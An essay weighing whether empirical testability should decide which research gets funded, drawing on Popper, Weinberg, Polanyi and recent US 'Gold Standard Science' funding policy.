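# Should Empirical Verifiability Decide Which Research Gets Funded?

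## What it means for testability to decide where research money goes

People who fund research have to choose among proposals long before anyone knows which will turn out well. They can consider empirical verifiability, which is whether people other than the author will be able to check the results against observation or experiment. For example, a foundation might have money for only one of two proposals. A laboratory offers to test whether a new coating makes batteries last longer and to report its measurements in two years. A group of theorists offers to work out how gravity behaves at very short distances, but it may be forty years before any instrument can test their answer. The theory could matter far more than the coating if it is right, but the foundation's present staff may never find out whether it is.

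A research project's horizon is the time between paying for it and learning whether it was right or useful. A long horizon is not evidence that a theory is false. Philosophers of science distinguish the question of which ideas to work on, which they call pursuit-worthiness, from the question of which ideas to believe. *Rationally warranted promise* describes pursuit-worthiness as a puzzle that working researchers often face, since they must pick ideas that are still undeveloped or lack conclusive evidence. Funders face the same puzzle with other people's ideas and a fixed budget.

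### How funders give out money

Project grants fund much academic research. Researchers write a proposal, other specialists score it against the agency's criteria, a panel may meet to discuss borderline cases, and the agency decides. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made 8,377 awards from 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025, a success rate of 19%, with an average award of $260,362, according to figures that Monmouth University took from the agency's financial report. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) estimates that writing one proposal takes about 25 to 50 days, which at success rates of 10 to 25% means 100 to 500 person-days for each funded project. The paper also cites a theoretical argument that proposals need promising preliminary data, and that this may lead reviewers towards safer ideas. If so, testability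 already has some influence on grants even where no rule mentions it.

Other funding goes to people or institutions rather than to specific projects. Governments give universities block funding, and the US National Institutes of Health once gave a few outstanding scientists long-term support, in some cases for life. Staddon, an emeritus professor of psychology at Duke University, would like more funding of this kind for basic science. He argues that an applied project has a goal fixed in advance, such as building a working engine, while the questions in basic science emerge from the work, so nobody can list them in a proposal.

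Telescopes and particle accelerators need a third arrangement, because they cost too much for ordinary grants and many scientists share them. Philanthropy also funds research, and it is older than any of the public agencies. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues point out in *Alternative Models of Research Funding* that the Medici family paid for Galileo's work and wealthy French benefactors helped Marie Curie, whereas the NSF dates from 1950 and the European Research Council from 2007.

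Gigerenzer and colleagues distinguish curiosity-driven research, in which scientists choose the question, from mission-directed research, in which a government, company or charity chooses it. By their figures, only 17% of Horizon Europe, the European Union's €95.5 billion research programme, goes to curiosity-driven work. This distinction is separate from whether research is testable. One of their examples of curiosity-driven research, early work on mRNA vaccines for cancer, was as open to experiment as other medical research.

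### Verifiable, falsifiable, testable

Verifying a claim usually means confirming it, but in arguments about funding, verification has to include checks that could count against the claim as well as for it. The White House science office, OSTP (2025), includes both outcomes when it defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis by several methods and consistently get results that "confirm or refute it". It reserves the word "replicability" for repeating the same study with the same methods and getting the same result.

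A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces it to a contrast that struck him as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which physicists of the time thought very unlikely, and the theory would have failed if astronomers in 1919 had found otherwise. But Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict Freud's psychoanalysis. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans can prove it. Popper accepted that refutation is less certain in practice, since the observation may itself be mistaken, and scientists often keep a theory that some of the evidence contradicts.

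Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from everything else, but he thought unscientific theories could be enlightening. So someone can accept his criterion and still want to fund work that fails it.

The theorists' claim about gravity at short distances may well rule out some observations, but nobody can make them. A claim is testable in principle if some conceivable observation would bear on it, and testable in practice if the means and time to make that observation are now available. Even a plain question of fact can be testable in principle but far from testable in practice. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg asked what it would take to measure the genetic effect of very low doses of radiation on mice. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about the yearly exposure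 that regulators then accepted for people, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

At 60% confidence the number falls to 195 million, which is still impractically large, but the drop shows that testability in practice depends partly on how sure one wants to be and how much one will spend. Other experiments provided indirect evidence that the effect at low doses was not proportional to the dose, though Weinberg thought this evidence only suggestive. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions it cannot answer yet. This distinction probably matters most to a funder, and it is often the hardest to draw in advance. Speculative theory, meaning theoretical work whose central claims nobody can yet test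 in practice, contains both kinds of question.

### Three things that people run together

Calling a proposal "testable" can mean that observation could show its central claim to be wrong, that the project will soon produce measurable results, or that the results will be useful. The battery project meets all three descriptions, so it is a poor example for telling them apart.

Darwin spent eight years describing barnacle species. Any naturalist with specimens could check the descriptions, but the work had no practical application and would have disappointed a funder who wanted results after two years. Staddon mentions it as a likely source of Darwin's later insight into evolution, which no reviewer could have foreseen. Research can also make visible progress without being tested. Physicists working on string theory, a proposed account of gravity and particles that no experiment has yet confirmed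 or refuted, have published new mathematical results year after year. Weinberg's radiation problem shows that an estimate can be useful even when no one can check it directly. A regulator who must set an exposure limit needs some estimate of the harm from low doses, but a two-year project would not bring a direct check any closer.

### Gate, weight and checkpoint

Many disputes about testability in research funding are over how funders should use it. They can use it as a gate, rejecting any proposal whose claims nobody can test in practice, whatever its other merits. They can use it as a weight, one factor among others. Or they can use it as a checkpoint, funding the research first and later asking for evidence before paying more.

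Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, drew on his time as science adviser to the first President Bush to propose scoring research from 1 to 10 on six questions, including its potential for fundamental new understanding, its effect on other sciences and its contribution to security, the economy or the quality of life. The funder adds up the scores, and can agree beforehand to give some questions more weight. None of the six is about testability, but a funder could add it as a seventh. A theory that scores 9 on each of Bromley's questions and 1 on testability would then get 55 points, beating an experiment that scores 7 on each of the six and 10 on testability, which would get 52. If testability counted double, the experiment would win by 62 to 56. If testability were a gate instead of a weighted score, the theory would be rejected regardless of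 its other scores.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, uses checkpoints. Its *Heilmeier Catechism* is a list of eight questions for every proposed programme, and the last is what "the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success" will be. These exams need not be experiments. Popper's procedure for testing a theory begins with a formal step, looking for internal contradictions, and a funder could ask the gravity theorists to do this in their third year. But an official who rejected every proposal that had no answer to the eighth question would be using it as a gate.

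Recent American policy shows how easily these roles blur. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of May 2025, lists nine properties that federal science should have, including that it be "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses". A theorist could easily read this as a gate. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* is milder. It directs agencies to "prioritize" such research, which makes falsifiability a weight. NSF's *Gold standard science* is milder still, since it acknowledges that not every project will fit all nine properties and confirms that the agency's criteria for judging proposals have not changed. In August 2025, the White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* added checkpoints, with benchmarks for each award and a yearly review for "substantial progress". The same order directs agencies to divide research grants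 between recipients likely to produce immediate results and recipients who might achieve a breakthrough later. This instruction applies to the whole collection of grants, so no test of a single proposal could satisfy it.

### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

A checkpoint that falls before the end of the horizon has to use a proxy measure, something measurable now that stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet. Citation counts are the best-known example. Schweiger and colleagues observe that funders who say they support "excellence" without defining it often end up counting citations, although specialists in such counts hold that they capture only one aspect of quality, a paper's influence on other research, and may capture even that imperfectly.

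An imperfect proxy gets worse when money depends on it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. Suppose citations follow quality fairly closely as long as nobody gains by them. Once grants depend on citation counts, researchers can win more money by splitting one study into three papers, citing friends who will return the favour, and moving into crowded fields where more people can cite them. Counts then rise without the research improving, so a high count is weaker evidence of quality than it was before.

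The law applies to both of the foundation's proposals, but the risk is greater for the gravity theory. The battery laboratory could tune its coating to the standard charging test, so that it does better in the test than in a car, but use in a car would eventually expose the difference. The gravity theory could be judged only by proxies for forty years, and if those proxies became less reliable, the problem could go unnoticed for as long.

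### Weinberg's criteria for scientific choice

Bromley credits Weinberg with pioneering the analysis of how to choose between fields of science. Weinberg was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee when his paper *Criteria for scientific choice* first appeared in 1963 (Weinberg, 1964). He expected that scientists would one day ask for more support than society could give. Someone would then have to choose between fields with little in common, such as high-energy physics and oceanography.

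He proposed two internal criteria, which specialists in a field can judge: whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. He thought the external criteria, which concern what the field does for everyone else, were more important. These are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit. He defined scientific merit as how much a field contributes to and "illuminates" neighboring sciences.

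Testability is not on the list, and the closest criterion is readiness for exploitation. Weinberg's grades for five fields, reproduced in *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, show that readiness could settle little by itself. Molecular biology scored at the top on nearly every criterion. High-energy physics had excellent people who knew exactly what experiments to do next, but he rated it poorly because it seemed remote from other sciences and its bearing on human welfare and technology was "essentially nil". He added that these low grades would not have bothered him if the field had been cheap. He thought the behavioural sciences mattered to every part of human life, but doubted that their practitioners saw clearly how to attack the important problems. He thought nuclear energy deserved strong support even if it got very low marks for its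 personnel and its relation to other sciences. Each criterion is therefore weighed with the others, and a field can fail one and still be funded.

Victor Weisskopf, then head of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted the criteria but rejected the grade for high-energy physics. In *Two Open Letters*, his exchange with Weinberg, he argued that relativity, too, had little relevance to most scientific work, yet its insight into space and time would have justified even more effort than high-energy physics was getting. Weinberg replied that relativity had been a cheap discovery and that he did not object to cheap discoveries. He preferred to compare high-energy physics with quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, because all of physical science had been held up for lack of it in 1926. He wrote that, "admittedly in retrospect", he would have seen great urgency in pursuing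 it.

Both replies bear on speculative theory. Theorists cost far less than accelerators, so an argument against an expensive experiment does not automatically count against them. But funders must decide without hindsight, and Weinberg's criteria offer little help in recognising the next quantum mechanics before it has illuminated anything. He later counted setting priorities within science among the questions that science cannot answer, because they concern what is valuable and not only what is true. That seems right, but people who agree about what is valuable can still disagree about testability, since they may expect different results when theorists work for decades without experiments, or when funders refuse to pay them.

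There are three main positions. The first is that funders should support research that can soon be tested, because without tests they cannot reliably tell real progress from apparent progress. The second is that they should fund theory before anyone can test it, because some of the most valuable knowledge starts out that way and may come too late, or never, if funders wait. The third is that they should hold a portfolio of research that varies in risk, time horizon and testability, and treat testability as an advantage for a proposal but not the deciding factor.

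## The case for funding what can be tested soon

People who want funders to favour testable research worry that a funder who pays for speculative theories cannot tell whether the money is achieving anything, and so cannot know when to stop. They can hold this view without thinking that speculative theories are false or worthless. Four arguments lead to it, and a funder could accept some and reject others.

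### Frequent tests correct more errors

The error-correction argument has two premises. The first is that most new ideas in science are wrong, as Jay Bhattacharya acknowledged in *Launching a Second Scientific Revolution* (2026), a speech he gave as director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The second is that researchers usually give up or repair a wrong idea only after a test goes against it. If both premises are true, a field that tests its ideas more often will correct its errors sooner. A field with a two-year cycle has twenty chances to correct itself in forty years, while the gravity theorists in the earlier example have only one, at the end.

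A simple calculation shows how much frequent testing could matter. Suppose that each new idea has a 10% chance of being right, that tests never mislead, and that researchers replace each failed idea with a new one. The chance that the field has found the right answer is 10% after one test and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, after twenty. Theorists with only one test would need a first idea that was 88% likely to be right to do as well. These assumptions overstate the advantage of the field that tests quickly, since real tests do mislead and a replacement often shares the faults of the idea before it. They also treat the two fields' questions as equally important, which people who want to fund theory would dispute.

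The best evidence for the first premise comes from fields that run experiments. Amy de Bruïne recounts in *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the drug company Amgen looked into 53 breakthrough papers and found that only six held up. When volunteers repeated 100 psychology studies, only about 40 attempts gave results similar to the original. Theories that nobody can test presumably contain errors too, and no one can find them by repeating an experiment. But the figures also show that errors can survive in testable research until someone pays to look for them. Ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer grants for replication. The error-correction argument supports funding replication at least as well as it supports choosing testable proposals.

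### What reviewers go by when there are no data

If reviewers cannot judge a line of work by whether its predictions came true, they will rely more on how persuasive its advocates are, how many colleagues have joined them and how senior those colleagues are. None of these is a reliable guide to whether a theory is right, so money in a field without data will tend to go to whatever is already popular.

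Attractive theories have misled good scientists in the history of physics. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin and Peter Tait proposed that atoms were tiny vortices in the ether, a fluid that physicists then believed filled space. Neither the ether nor the vortex atoms turned out to exist. The historian Helge Kragh says in Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* that the theory's rich mathematics fascinated people, who thought it could occupy mathematicians for centuries.

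The psychology results suggest that researchers still follow fashions even when they can run experiments. But experiments give someone with no standing in the field a way to show that a fashionable idea is wrong, which is probably the most this argument can establish.

### Public money and the work it displaces

Taxpayers pay for much research but cannot judge most of it themselves. If they are owed an account of what their money achieved, and that account is of little use unless someone independent can check it, then public funders should prefer work whose results outsiders can check. A programme evaluator writing in Science 2.0's *How Can The Public Know The Billions Of Dollars Given To Academia* (2026) explains that agencies' decisions depend partly on whether researchers can measure their progress and prove it. The argument applies less to a private foundation, whose donors may take risks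 with their own money. Even a government could give an honest account of a theory programme by reporting that competent people did careful work on a hard question, but the public still would not know whether the answer was right.

A simpler argument is opportunity cost. Budgets are limited and funders reject many proposals that could have succeeded, so every grant for work that may never be tested takes money from work that might soon produce results. NSF rejects most of the proposals it receives, and at least one of those rejected probably deserved the money more than the weakest theory grant did.

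How much this matters depends on what theory costs. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist and one of the harshest critics of speculative theory, writes in Backreaction's *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019) that string theorists may have wasted tax money for decades, but she concedes that "theorists are not expensive". The costs become serious when theorists' guesses determine what an expensive machine should look for, and her example is a proposed $40 billion particle collider.

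### What the critics in physics ask for

*Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), a comment article in *Nature* by the mathematician George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk, is the best-known recent appeal for testability in physics. Ellis and Silk objected to colleagues who had begun to argue that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not be tested. Some versions of string theory predict that every known type of particle has an undiscovered partner. CERN's Large Hadron Collider had found none, but Ellis and Silk pointed out that supporters could always say the partners were too heavy for it to produce. They also complained that the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of a vast number with different physical constants, could explain those constants whatever astronomers observed.

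They would ask any theorist what possible observation would persuade him or her to abandon the theory. If there is none, they argued, the theory is not scientific. Peter Woit, a Columbia University physicist and long-standing critic of string theory, backed them in a blog post also titled *Defend the Integrity of Physics*, arguing that admitting when a cherished idea has failed is central to science.

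Ellis and Silk's article contains no proposal about grants. They asked for a conference, suggested that journals file speculative work under headings such as mathematical cosmology, and said that some physics departments could rethink how far such work dominates them. Only the last suggestion involves money, through hiring. At the conference, held in Munich a year later, David Gross, a Nobel laureate who supports string theory, accepted that the philosopher Richard Dawid's non-empirical arguments for the theory justify working on it but do not validate it. Ellis told Quanta Magazine that this "seems to me a good position". He seems to have cared more about what physicists claim for string theory than about whether it should be funded.

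Hossenfelder makes a different complaint in Nautilus' *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics*. She argues that theorists have spent forty years trying to make their theories prettier, although ugliness in a theory is not a problem that needs solving. She writes that this produced "ten-thousands of wrong predictions" of new particles, extra dimensions and symmetries that the LHC was supposed to find. The number is a rough estimate, which she says can be reached by counting papers or by multiplying the number of researchers by their average output. Many of those predictions were rival guesses about the same thing, so most were bound to fail even if theorists were on the right track. That none succeeded, by her account, is more telling than the number that failed.

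But experimenters could test these predictions, and did. A funder who required only that a theory be falsifiable would have paid for nearly all of them. Hossenfelder wants theorists to take more care before the test by working on mathematically well-defined problems, especially inconsistencies such as the conflict between particle physics and the theory of gravity. Funders who followed her advice would stop treating popularity among colleagues as a sign of merit and would refuse to pay for the $40 billion collider. They might still support theorists whose work was decades from a test, since she told one reader that string theory's original motivation was fine and that its failing was that nobody had ever shown it to solve the problem.

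### Does the American order decide what gets funded?

The US government has gone further than the physicists by writing falsifiability into policy. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, the White House's executive order of May 2025, calls for science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings, structured for falsifiability, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest. News coverage treated the order as a rule about funding. The Washington Examiner's *Trump orders overhaul of science funding in latest blow to establishment* reported that agencies were to focus on reproducible and falsifiable research.

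Taken alone, the order governs only how people conduct research and how the government uses it, and has no clause on which grants an agency should award. It defines Gold Standard Science as science "conducted in a manner" that has the nine properties. Agencies must update their policies on producing and using scientific information. Government employees, and contractors where practicable, must follow new rules when they handle data or advise on decisions.

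The two documents that followed do cover how grants are chosen. In June 2025 OSTP told agencies to apply the nine tenets to outside research as well as their own, "from the selection phase throughout closeout", and to promote proposals with testable hypotheses and measurable criteria for falsifying them. The White House's August order on grant oversight added that applicants should commit to following the Gold Standard guidance, and that agencies should favour institutions with a record of doing so. It also put political appointees in charge of reviewing awards and forbade them to defer routinely to peer reviewers. In the terms used earlier, falsifiability became a weight in selection rather than a gate, and the tenets as a whole became a promise about conduct.

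At first, little changed in practice. Daniel (2025), in *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*, reported that the agencies' plans mostly continued or extended existing policies. NIH (2025) welcomed the chance to "reaffirm its continued commitment". In October 2026, Reason complained in *The NIH Plan To Strengthen ‘Replication and Reproducibility’ Will Not Check Anything* (2026) that NIH had asked its own grantees whether it should audit them.

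In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed a rule that would turn much of the August order into binding regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), senior appointees would check awards against the president's priorities before agencies issued them, and agencies could end a grant whenever they judged that to be in their interest. Summaries differ on what the rule would mean for testability. The National Law Review describes a requirement to fund "only" Gold Standard Science, which could exclude proposals that fell short of that standard. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *OMB Proposed Rule to Ensure Federal Financial Awards Align with Administration Priorities* (2026) describes a commitment that recipients would make. The law firm Faegre Drinker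 (2026) notes that the proposal does not define Gold Standard Science further. Much would therefore depend on the appointees who applied it.

Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule until after 11 December 2026 (Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026). More than 100 organisations have since complained to Congress that other agencies, including NSF, are proposing similar rules (Inside Higher Ed, *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026).

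The same administration is also asking for research that a strict falsifiability test would exclude. AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026) describes July 2026 budget guidance that prioritizes foundational research, including mathematics, where theorems are proved rather than tested by experiment. The guidance also calls for more fast grants for exploratory projects. OSTP also recommended "golden tickets", which would let risky proposals bypass ordinary peer review.

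### Who should judge

Supporters of the order argue that science has been failing by its own standards. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, said before the signing that the existing system had brought "diminishing returns, wasted resources, and public distrust". Bhattacharya argues that when findings do not replicate, doctors and patients rely on things that are not true. Kratsios defends the role of appointees on the democratic grounds that they represent the people who pay.

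Some critics dispute the diagnosis. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’*, a statement from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, cites survey evidence that trust in scientists rose between October 2023 and October 2024, though it remained lower than before the pandemic. The federation adds that the same administration's proposed budget cuts would make it harder to run studies powerful enough to be reliable. Others object to the enforcement of the order, under which a political appointee oversees the correction of scientific information. AERA's *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority* (2025) calls the August order an "unprecedented attack" on peer review. Maryam Zaringhalam of the Center for Open Science, a former OSTP official, told Daniel that the administration does not meet its own standard,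 citing a report commissioned by the Department of Energy that played down the effects of greenhouse gases and did not go through regular peer review.

Most of these objections would still apply even if the order did not mention falsifiability. They are about who decides whether research meets the standard, and whether those people also apply it to claims they like. One attraction of testability was that it would make funding depend less on the opinions of powerful people. Much of that advantage disappears if appointees can decide what counts as falsifiable without a detailed definition to constrain them.

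### Exploratory work and long-term observation

The main objection to making testability a strict requirement for funding is that it would exclude research that tests nothing yet but makes later tests possible. *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) supports the government's aim of making research more trustworthy, but points out that hypotheses "must come from somewhere" and that some of the most important discoveries began with observation, theory or research that followed no fixed protocol.

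Long-term observation has the same difficulty. A team that counts the birds in one forest every spring has no hypothesis to refute in its first year, but its record becomes more useful the longer it runs. If a funder rejects the survey because it has no hypothesis yet, then thirty years later someone with a good hypothesis about why the birds are declining will have no record to test it against. A strict testability requirement could therefore reduce how much testing scientists do in the long run.

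People who favour testability can reply that they would demand it of a research programme over time, not of every grant. Individual projects could explore, observe or calculate as long as the programme as a whole eventually faces a test. Lupia and colleagues suggest something close to this when they ask agencies to apply the nine tenets mainly to findings on which many studies converge, and less to single studies. In their example, the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not individually meet every tenet, but together they do.

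This reply keeps the bird survey eligible for funding, and it seems right, but it needs a deadline because a programme can promise a test indefinitely. Ellis and Silk had this worry about the undiscovered partner particles, and Hossenfelder accuses theorists of moving their predictions "to the next larger particle collider" each time the current one finds nothing. So a funder would have to agree with the researchers at the start on what observation would count against the programme and when they expect to make it. Some fields can test sooner by using a substitute for the real goal, as AI safety researchers do with proxy tasks, but such a test is informative only to the extent that the substitute resembles the real goal.

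The gravity theorists could name an observation that would test their theory, but it would be forty years away. A funder with a ten-year deadline would have to turn them down, however promising their ideas were. A funder who allowed forty years would lose the frequent correction that made testable research attractive, and would need some other reason to fund them.

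## The case for funding theory before it can be tested

Supporters of funding the gravity theorists despite the long wait argue that scientists often have to develop a theory before they can test it, and that nobody can predict which theories will matter. They add that theorists cost little and that scientists choose problems better than officials do. Many of their best-known examples, however, are of research that had no foreseeable use but that scientists could often test quite soon.

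### Theory can tell experimenters what to look for

Sometimes only a theory gives experimenters a reason to measure a particular thing. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 calculations on electricity and magnetism implied that electromagnetic waves exist. Heinrich Hertz detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, and Guglielmo Marconi later used them for radio. Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, argues that Maxwell and Hertz deserve nearly all the credit for radio, although neither cared whether the work was useful. A funder who demanded a test within ten years would have dropped Maxwell long before Hertz's experiment, and without Maxwell's theory Hertz would have had little reason to look for the waves.

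The general argument is that scientists will not make some observations, or will not understand them, until a theory predicts them. A funder who refuses to pay for a theory until it can be tested may therefore delay the test. Maxwell's theory is easier to defend on these grounds than the gravity theorists' work, though, because it also described electrical effects that physicists could already measure. This gave them some reason to trust the theory before Hertz found the waves it predicted.

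Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who denied that science has one fixed method, made the stronger claim that scientists may fail to recognise evidence against an accepted theory until they have a rival theory to compare it with. His favourite example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Physicists had known about it for decades without being able to show that it conflicted with the thermodynamics of the time. Einstein's theory, in which invisible molecules keep striking the particles, made the conflict clear. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should develop theories that contradict an accepted theory even when the evidence for it is good.

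If rival theories help expose errors in accepted ones, a funder who wants errors corrected has a reason to pay for theory as well as experiments. But a rival theory can do this only if it disagrees with the accepted one about something observable. Gravity theorists could therefore help, but only if their work contradicted existing physics in a way that present instruments can detect.

Feyerabend also thought that scientists could reasonably keep working on a theory despite serious difficulties, and he set no time limit. He was willing to call a theory's decline short even if it lasted fifty or a hundred years. His advice therefore can't help a funder decide when to stop supporting a theory.

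### Do agencies already favour hypothesis testing?

Some philosophers think that funding agencies ask for testable hypotheses too early. In 2009 Maureen O'Malley and colleagues argued that American and British agencies treat experiments mainly as tests of existing hypotheses. They also objected that agencies limit exploratory grants to the early stages of research, even though many projects need to move back and forth between exploring and testing. Haufe (2013), in *Why do funding agencies favor hypothesis testing?*, argues that agencies have little idea how to recognise good exploratory work. A hypothesis makes the reviewers' job easier because they can see from it what would count as success. Case Western Reserve University's *Philosophy faculty member examines hypothesis vs exploratory funding divide* quotes some of his evidence, including NIH advice that a strong application is "driven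 by a strong, solid hypothesis".

Physics Today's *Newton didn't frame hypotheses. Why should we?* puts less of the blame on the agencies. It reports that the word "hypothesis" appears nowhere in NSF's guide to proposals and only once in NIH's, yet experts on grant writing warn that reviewers may reject a proposal without a hypothesis as a "fishing expedition". The Good Science Project quotes similar advice that applicants for NIH's exploratory grants do not have to supply preliminary data but are typically more successful if they do.

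None of this shows a bias against theory in general. In *What makes an exploratory project good?*, Haufe (2013) says that exploratory work is hard to judge because theory plays a smaller part in it, and describes hypothesis testing as "strongly theory-driven". An agency that became more willing to fund the yearly bird survey, which produces data without a theory, would not necessarily help the gravity theorists, who have a theory but no data.

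A rule requiring hypotheses may also constrain research less than its wording suggests. FONDECYT, Chile's main fund for basic science, stated in 1998 that it funded only projects that would verify or demonstrate working hypotheses. It gave Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, a three-year grant to test the idea that brain cells fire in synchrony to group an object's features. Earlier experimenters had mostly shown simple images to animals that were anaesthetised or staring at a fixed point. Maldonado planned to record brain activity in alert cats as they looked freely at natural scenes. About $123,000 of the roughly $166,000 budget went on equipment and running costs.

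The cats did not look around much and were hard to train, so the laboratory began using monkeys. Its main findings were about how eye movements relate to synchronised firing, and they answered questions outside the original hypothesis. Researchers there were still using the method two decades later, including in work on people with low vision. The hypothesis helped Maldonado get the money, but the laboratory was free to do more than test it. This is only one case, from a laboratory that went on to do well. Its proposal also offered a real test, and a theorist without one could not have met the same rule so easily.

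### If nobody can predict what will pay

In January 1945 a BBC programme asked the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the chemist Michael Polanyi what technical uses relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with the theory's equation E = mc². In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) says that Einstein could not have foreseen this, because scientists still had to make a dozen or more major discoveries first. He concludes that science advances by unpredictable steps and that its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable".

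Flexner also cites group theory, which began as abstract mathematics and became the basis of the quantum theory of spectroscopy. Another of his examples is Einstein's work in 1924 and 1925 on how an ideal gas would behave near absolute zero. Scientists largely overlooked the result because every known gas turns to liquid before it gets that cold, but some fifteen years later the physicist Fritz London used it to help explain why very cold liquid helium flows so easily.

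Some of these examples make a stronger case for funding speculative theory than others. Russell and Polanyi failed to foresee a use for relativity, but astronomers had tested it in 1919, so a funder who cared only about testability might well have supported Einstein. The work on cold gases is more like that of the gravity theorists, because at first nobody knew of anything in nature that it described.

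Feyerabend's doubts about forecasting lead to a more general argument. A funder who compares two projects by their expected results has to choose a cutoff date for counting them. But findings can become more valuable after that date, often because another field needs them. In 1910, a physicist studying the radiation from hot bodies was contributing to quantum theory. The same work now helps explain the greenhouse effect, but a funder in 1910 who wanted to support climate research would have had no reason to choose it. If nobody can estimate such later benefits, a forecast justifies choosing one project over the other only when someone needs an answer by a particular date.

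This seems right about new lines of research but too strong about established ones. Specialists can often say roughly what a laboratory will produce in the next two years with a method that already works. If forecasts were worthless, a funder would have no more reason to choose theory than experiment, and it would make more sense to reject the obvious cranks and draw lots among the rest. The battery laboratory would then have the same chance as the gravity theorists. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses partial lotteries of this kind as a response to reviewers' frequent disagreement over the same proposals.

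It is not clear that scientists make more unexpected discoveries when they have no practical aim. Ruphy and Bedessem (2016) argue that use-inspired research produces more of them. One of Flexner's own examples comes from a rayon factory, where an accident cut off the water used in spinning the fibre and the workers found that the process went better without it. *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019) suggests that debates about science policy should focus less on the freedom to set the agenda and more on keeping research flexible. Theorists may find it easier to stay flexible, since they can change direction without replacing a laboratory.

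A more modest version of the argument is that funders tend to undervalue benefits that arrive late and in other fields, so they should give theory somewhat more than their forecasts suggest. To know how much more, they would need to count failures as well as successes, and Flexner lists only successes. He concedes that his approach would waste money, but argues that all the waste in developing bacteriology was trivial compared with its benefits. He may be right about bacteriology, but the same may not hold for every field.

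### How much theory does its low cost justify?

Theorists mostly need salaries, time and colleagues. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton began work in 1933 and still had no building of its own in 1939. Its mathematicians were guests of Princeton University's mathematics department, and Flexner, its founding director, rented an office. A funder that cannot tell which ideas will succeed can back more of them when each one is cheap. If a theorist costs $100,000 a year and an experiment costs $10 million, the price of the experiment would support ten theorists for ten years.

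This is probably the best reply to the objection that unpredictability gives no reason to prefer theory. But ten cheap projects still waste money if all of them are hopeless, so the reply works only if a theorist's chance of success is not too much lower than the experiment's. A funder who cannot estimate the chances does not know whether that is true.

Funding even good theorists brings diminishing returns. In *Theoretical research without projects*, Navascués and Budroni (2018) model a research group's output as a function of its budget and assume that each additional euro adds no more than the one before. In one of the functions they consider, output is proportional to the budget raised to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, a group must quadruple its budget to double its output, so the first million euros buys as much research as the next three million. A funder should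 therefore stop adding money to theory once the next euro would do more good elsewhere. The low cost of theory can justify supporting some theorists in many fields, but not every theorist who applies.

Navascués and Budroni also think that project grants are a bad way to pay theorists, because theorists cannot plan a discovery and would already have proved a theorem if they knew how. They would instead fund people according to recent output. In their simplest scheme, each group's share of the next budget equals its share of the latest output. If two groups receive 50 each and produce 6 and 4 units of research, they next receive 60 and 40. They prove that, under certain assumptions, some schemes of this kind bring total output close to its maximum after many rounds.

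The scheme needs an agreed measure of output, and the paper leaves the choice open. That choice is the main difficulty for speculative theory, because researchers can publish as many papers about a wrong theory as about a right one. Rewarding recent output could also hurt theorists who spend years on one hard problem. Navascués and Budroni see stubbornly following a single line of research as a sign of sterility, but Feyerabend thought such persistence could be worthwhile.

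### Letting scientists choose

Polanyi compares science to a huge jigsaw puzzle that a group of people must finish as quickly as possible. If each person takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few will fit together. If one person directs everyone else, the group can do little more than that person could alone. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can see which pieces others have just placed and look for the next one that fits. Scientists do the same when they read each other's results and choose problems that suit their own skills. No funder knows everything that these scientists know between them, so Polanyi would let scientists choose their problems and would give grants to the people and subjects that scientific opinion considers most promising.

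The argument is a reason not to decide funding by any single rule about testability. An official applying such a rule would see only that a theory has no test, even when a specialist might recognize that it needs ten more years of mathematics before it can predict anything.

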